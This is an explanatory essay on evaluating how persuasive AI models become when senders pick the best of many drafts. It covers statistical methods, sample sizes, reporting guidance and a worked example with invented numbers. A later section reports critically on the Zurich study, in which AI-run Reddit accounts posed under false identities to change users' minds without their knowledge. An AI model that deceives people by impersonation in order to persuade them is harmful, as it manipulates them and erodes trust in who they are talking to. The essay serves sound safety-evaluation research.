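The laboratory first fixes the model, the task, the prompt and the sampling settings, including the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. The task might be to argue for a particular policy in 200 words. The model then writes 100 messages, and the laboratory tests all of them, because editing them or removing weak ones would already be selection. If the model refuses some requests, the laboratory reports how often.

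Next, the evaluators recruit consenting participants, ask their opinion, randomly assign each to read either one message or an unrelated text, and then ask again. Each message might get 100 readers. The group that reads the unrelated text should be much larger, because it is the control for every message.

A random-effects model then separates real differences between messages from chance. It treats the 100 messages as a sample of everything the AI might have written for that request, and estimates the mean and spread of the effects of all such messages. Hewitt and colleagues did this for campaign ads. They also allowed for the control group shared by all the ads in an experiment, because chance error in that group moves every estimate in the same direction. A laboratory that treated this error as separate noise in each estimate would subtract too much noise and understate the spread.

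Some survey problems distort the average measured effect much more than the differences between ads. In the 2018 ad experiments, people in the control group were more likely to answer "no opinion", probably because they didn't know the candidate. Hewitt and colleagues dropped those answers, which seems to have shifted all the effects in an experiment by about the same amount.

Random-effects models are not unusual in AI evaluation. NIST, the US standards agency, applied a closely related method to 22 language models on three benchmarks in its report AI 800-3, partly to show where the variation in scores came from.

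The laboratory can then put the mean and spread into the earlier formula to calculate the selected message's expected effect for several values of n and response budgets. To check part of this curve directly, it can split the 100 messages at random into ten groups of ten, take the top scorer in each group, and show those ten winners to new participants, which avoids the winner's curse. The winners' average effect among the new participants estimates what a sender would get by testing ten messages on 1,000 people, without assuming that the messages' effects follow a bell curve. Retesting only the overall winner would be a weaker check, since one message could easily be better or worse than the formula predicts.

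### An example with two models

All the numbers in this example are invented. A laboratory tests 100 messages from each of two models, with 100 people per message and a shared control group of 5,000, for a total of 25,000 people. Individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale. The laboratory estimates that Model X's messages have an average effect of 6 points with a spread of 1, while Model Y's have an average effect of 4 points with a spread of 3.

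The evaluation would report persuasion with no selection, with selection by a stated noisy signal, and with selection by a perfect verifier as an upper bound. The table gives the noisy-signal results for two response budgets, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Effect of the message used, in points | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 6.0 (5.1 to 6.9) | 4.0 (3.0 to 5.0) |
| Best of 10, tested on 200 people | 6.3 (5.4 to 7.3) | 6.2 (4.8 to 7.5) |
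| Best of 10, tested on 1,000 people | 6.6 (5.5 to 7.9) | 7.5 (5.9 to 9.0) |
| Best of 10, perfect verifier | 7.5 (5.8 to 9.0) | 8.6 (7.0 to 10.0) |

Model X is clearly more persuasive on average. But a sender who can test ten messages on 200 people would do about equally well with either model, and one who can test them on 1,000 people would probably do better with Model Y. A report that gave only the average would therefore understate the risk from Model Y.

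A report that gave only the perfect-verifier line would overstate how persuasive a sender's chosen message could be, and the error grows with n. With a perfect verifier and 1,000 drafts, Model Y's best message would have an effect of 13.7 points. A sender who tested drafts on 1,000 people, divided equally among them, would get about 7.6 points at most, even if the model wrote a million drafts. The perfect-verifier line can still rule out danger. If it stays low for every plausible n, the laboratory doesn't need to know how well anyone can select.

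A report without intervals would make Model Y's lead after selection look much more certain than it is. The experiment is large enough to show that Model X has the higher average, but not which model is ahead after selection. Model Y's lead of about one point with 1,000 test subjects has an interval from roughly −0.9 to 2.5.

For Model Y, the ten group winners' scores in the first round would average about 10 points, while their true effects would average about 7.5. With 500 new readers for each winner and 5,000 new people in the control group, the second round would measure the average true effect to within about 1.8 points. If the result were 4 or 12, the laboratory should suspect the formula's assumptions.

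### How many participants?

Estimating a spread takes far more people than estimating an average. For a fixed number of participants, the estimate of the spread is most precise when the reliability of each message's score is about one half. At that reliability, the laboratory needs about 125 messages to estimate the spread to within a quarter of its true value. The number of people it needs per message depends on the size of the spread.

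| True spread, in points | Readers per message | Readers in total |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 69 | about 9,000 |
| 1 | 625 | about 78,000 |
| 0.5 | 2,500 | about 310,000 |

This problem arose in practice with the campaign ads. Hewitt and colleagues could not rule out a spread of zero for the 2020 downballot races with about 102,000 respondents and 189 ads, but they could for the presidential race with about 303,000 respondents and 292 ads.

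Asking for people's opinions beforehand reduces the number of participants needed. If the earlier answer has a correlation of 0.8 with the later one, adjusting for it cuts that number by 64%. When the spread is small, a laboratory can also report only an upper limit. In the example, Model X's spread could be from 0 to about 1.7 points. That estimate is imprecise, but it is enough to conclude that choosing the best of ten messages probably adds less than 3 points.

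A laboratory that has tested 100 messages has no direct evidence about the best of 1,000, so the curve beyond n = 100 depends entirely on the assumed shape of the distribution. The spread may also differ between tasks, so a laboratory would have to repeat the experiment on several issues before it could say much about the model in general.

### Whose budget, and how long a wait?

The noisy line depends on which sender the laboratory assumes, so the laboratory could make a model look safe by assuming a sender with very few test subjects. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) raises a similar concern about AI developers' own policies. It grades these policies partly on whether developers try as hard to bring out a dangerous capability as the people they worry about would. It gave one developer 75% on this criterion. The developer had promised to match the resources of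 likely attackers, but hadn't said in enough detail what it assumed those resources were.

For persuasion, the report should give the number of people the sender can test on, the response the sender observes and how long that response takes to arrive. If the sender sees only clicks, the report would also need the correlation between clicks and the outcome that matters, but this experiment doesn't measure that correlation.

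Delay can change the ranking of the models. Suppose the sender tests ten messages on 1,000 people, but the results take so long to arrive that the messages' effects during the test have a correlation of only 0.5 with their effects by then. This halves the gain from selection for both models, leaving a total effect of 6.3 points for Model X and 5.8 for Model Y. Model X is ahead again because less of its effect depends on selection.

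### Would two laboratories get the same curve?

An evaluation probably couldn't report persuasion under selection at first. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that, besides the model, a result depends on the procedure used to draw out the capability, the scoring rule, the assumed threat and the sampling protocol. Changing any of these can change the result for the same model.

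The spread depends especially on how the laboratory generates the messages. At a temperature of zero, a model writes nearly the same message every time, so the spread is close to zero, but a sender can raise the temperature. Using only one prompt also makes the measured spread too small. If messages from the same prompt have a spread of 3 points and the averages for different prompts have a spread of 2, a sender who also varies the prompt is choosing from messages with a spread of 3.6. With a perfect verifier, choosing the best of ten then adds 5.5 points instead of 4.6. A laboratory could use several prompts and estimate the two kinds of spread separately with the random-effects model.

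Even identical protocols would give different results by chance. In the example, if two laboratories each tested 100 messages from Model Y, their estimates of its spread would differ by more than half a point about a third of the time.

Shared reference messages would help explain larger disagreements. The red-team paper recommends testing a procedure on a positive control, a reference model already known to have the capability, to find out how often the procedure detects it. Persuasion laboratories could similarly add the same 20 old messages to every experiment. If two laboratories got different effects for those messages, the cause would be their participants or questions. If they agreed on the old messages but not on the new ones, they should look at how they generated the new ones.

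### What current guidance asks for

The closest recommendations come from papers about other capabilities. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting results over a range of inference compute, the computing a model uses while answering, instead of at a single budget. A score at one budget is close to the model's best on some benchmarks but far below it on others. Newer models often outperform older ones only at larger budgets, so comparing models at one small budget becomes more misleading as they improve.

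For attempts to get a model to do something it should refuse, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends choosing the numbers of attempts in advance and reporting the success rate at each, so that a laboratory can't pick whichever number looks best afterwards. It also recommends reporting who or what judges success, when the attacker stops, how far the attempts depend on one another and how uncertain the result is. The same rule would suit persuasion, but the laboratory would have to fix two numbers in advance: how many messages the sender tries and how many people's responses the sender can see. Both are needed because picking the best of 100 messages could be a strong selection or a nearly random one, depending on how many responses the sender sees.

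Broader guidance concentrates on disclosing the method. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, requires at least a list of the methods used to bring out the model's abilities in each test. It also covers sampling settings, such as temperature, and limits on answering time, so that outsiders can judge whether the test resembles a realistic threat. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), a network of government institutes that evaluate AI, discusses experiments with elicitation, meaning efforts to get a model to show its full abilities. Both this document and a draft that NIST released for comment until the end of March 2026 cover only automated evaluations. NIST says in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". A laboratory that measured selection by human responses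 would have to adapt these documents, because software usually grades automated evaluations.

### The Reddit experiment

The most realistic test would use people who don't know they are in a study. Researchers linked to the University of Zurich tried this between November 2024 and March 2025 on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users. Users post an opinion, others argue against it, and the poster awards a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind.

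*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's own summary, reports that AI-run accounts replied to 1,061 posts. The team discarded posts that were later deleted, which left 478. Replies based only on the post earned a delta 17% of the time. When replies also used the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model guessed from their past posts, the rate was 18%. It was 9% for a model fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas, and 3% for human comments.

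This was a best-of-n experiment in the field. For each post, models wrote 16 candidate replies, and a language model judge chose one in a knockout tournament. But the design doesn't show what selection added, because every AI reply was a tournament winner and the human comments weren't selected in this way. The team could have measured the effect of selection by posting a randomly chosen candidate under some posts, but the summary doesn't describe such a group.

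The team told users about the experiment only afterwards. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts' false identities included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The forum bans AI-generated comments, but the researchers argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule, that disclosure would have made the study impossible, and that they had checked every comment for harm. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether the forum could still serve its purpose if its members no longer trusted that they were talking to people.

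Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that in April 2024 the university's ethics committee called the Reddit study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to follow Reddit's rules fully. The university says the lead researcher left before the study began and that responsibility lies with the researchers. According to the forum's moderators, the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning and at first defended publication, arguing that the risks were minimal.

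Reddit banned the accounts. It also said it was preparing formal legal demands, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The researchers apologised. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that they decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data. The ethics committee now plans stricter reviews and wants to coordinate with online communities before experiments.

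The secrecy didn't even guarantee a clean test. According to the team's summary, users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. But Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* reports that Reddit had removed 21 of the 34 accounts the researchers later disclosed.

### What consent still allows

Consent doesn't require telling people everything at the start. Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, who study misinformation, note that researchers sometimes tell participants a study's general subject, such as news consumption, and explain its exact purpose afterwards. Participants still need to know they are taking part in research and agree to the use of their data, and researchers must take steps to avoid harming them.

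This design can meet those conditions, but it can't measure how strangers would respond to an unwanted message. To study fraud, it would need a harmless substitute for payment, like the app that participants installed in the romance-baiting trial. The second round also shows people the most persuasive messages available, so the laboratory should choose a subject where changing someone's mind does little damage, and should correct any false claims afterwards. It can publish the curve but withhold the winning messages, which a fraudster or propagandist could copy.

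### Old tests and simulated people

Two substitutes avoid exposing anyone to new messages. The Reddit moderators mentioned one when they contrasted the Zurich study with work by OpenAI, which had used a downloaded copy of the forum's data to test its models' persuasiveness without experimenting on the forum's members. But the copy shows only which existing comments changed someone's mind, so another person or model has to judge how the poster would have reacted to a new comment.

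Archived A/B tests can show how well selection works on real people. A researcher could randomly split the readers of each old Upworthy headline into two halves, choose a winner using the first half's clicks, and see how it did with the second. Repeating this with smaller samples would test the noise formula on real responses. The typical Upworthy test had only about four headlines, so we can learn little from it about larger values of n. Human editors also wrote those headlines, and their spread may be quite different from a language model's. Old data also needs checking. Persson and colleagues began with 32,487 Upworthy tests and kept 3,603 usable pairs of headlines after removing tests with a known randomisation fault and making other exclusions.

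Simulated participants can respond to new messages, but they may get the size of the differences between messages wrong. In the Upworthy comparison, the model's raw answers gave an effect 39% as large as the human one. If a simulation shrank every difference between messages to 39% of its true size, a true spread of 3 points would look like 1.2, and a perfect verifier would appear to add less than half of what it does. Correcting the answers with human data narrowed the Upworthy gap. The two best corrections gave 62% and 68% of the human effect, and the remaining gap could be due to chance.

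The results in a public archive may also have been in a model's training data. Persson and colleagues checked for this by giving the model the first four words of 300 headlines and asking it to finish them. Its endings had little in common with the real ones, so it was probably predicting clicks rather than reproducing them from its training data. Anyone using a newer model would have to repeat the check.

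Before recruiting anyone, a laboratory could use replay to check its selection method and simulation to find prompts that produce varied messages. Persson and colleagues suggest then deciding how many people to recruit by weighing the cost of each participant against the expected loss from a wrong decision. They conclude that human data is more valuable when a mistake would cause a large loss and when the new messages are unlike those the simulation learned from. Both are likely to be true when a developer is deciding whether a new model is too persuasive to release.
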